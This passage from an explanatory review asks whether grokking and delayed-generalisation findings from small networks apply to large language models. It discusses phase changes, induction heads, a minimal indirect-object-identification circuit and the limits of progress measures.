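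On this view, delayed generalisation is a phase change that becomes visible with limited data and weight decay. Nanda trained small networks on several tasks and found that, with plenty of data, training and test loss dropped suddenly together. With less data and with weight decay, test loss dropped later than training loss. For the addition of five-digit numbers, the delay appeared with 700 training examples out of about 10 billion possible pairs. The delay can therefore occur when a network trains on a tiny share of the possible inputs, whereas the modular addition experiments use a large share.

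Language models usually have smooth loss curves, but Nanda argues that such a curve could be the sum of many small phase changes at different times. If 1,000 skills each lower the loss by 0.002, the total falls by 2, and no single drop stands out. The grammar study fits this explanation, since the training loss fell steadily from 7.59 to 4.00 while performance on the grammatical contrasts improved at different times. Chang and colleagues also found that the loss on individual tokens changed suddenly, at similar points in different runs. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, with only a small bump in the overall loss.

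Nanda calls the extension to realistic models speculative. Later evidence supports his claim that language models can improve suddenly, but not that they memorise first and generalise later. A model that rarely sees the same text twice gets better at predicting its training text and new text at the same time.

A sudden improvement can also come from components that develop gradually. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024), in which many attention heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp change. A researcher who looks for a single component that changes at the moment of the jump may therefore not find one.

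### Many tasks in one model

Even if the same kind of transition occurs in large models, the methods for studying it may not work on them. Nanda and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work and that their progress measures were specific to small networks on one task. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, which could also make its circuits different from those of a small network.

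Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, makes this argument from a simple language puzzle. The next word in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2 small solves such sentences using several kinds of attention heads in sequence. Adhikari trained tiny networks on a symbolic version with six names and only 60 possible inputs. All 60 were in the training data, so the experiment can test which algorithm the networks learned but not whether they generalise.

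A network with one attention head gave each of the two names in the sentence a probability of about one half. With two heads, it was always right. One head raised the scores of both names, and the other raised the right name and lowered the wrong one. Added together, their contributions are roughly

$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}$$

Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit may be more complicated because the model has to do many other things, but did not test this. The tiny networks also had shorter, more regular inputs and fewer layers, and another of Adhikari's results suggests that the number of layers matters by itself. A network with two layers and one head in each also learned the puzzle, but its second head depended on the output of the first. When Adhikari removed that output from the signal that determines where the second head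 looks, accuracy fell by almost 100%. The task was the same, so a network can learn a more sequential circuit even when it has no other tasks to learn. Training the same architecture on one task and then on many would test Adhikari's suggestion directly.

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings from grokking experiments carry over directly to large-scale pretraining. They point to differences in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes through the data. By this standard, a critical dataset size or a formula for the delay in generalisation, found for modular addition, cannot be used to predict when a language model will acquire a skill.

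They are more positive about the general idea that internal changes can come before visible ones. They cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to fill in missing words. The models began to direct attention along grammatical relations before their scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing this attention pattern delayed the improvement. They also cite Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who found that circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was still on a plateau.

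Such a circuit is also hard to follow through a long training run. Barez and colleagues report that the parts of a model that carry out an algorithm can change during training even though the algorithm stays the same. A progress measure tied to particular attention heads could therefore fall while the model keeps the ability being measured.
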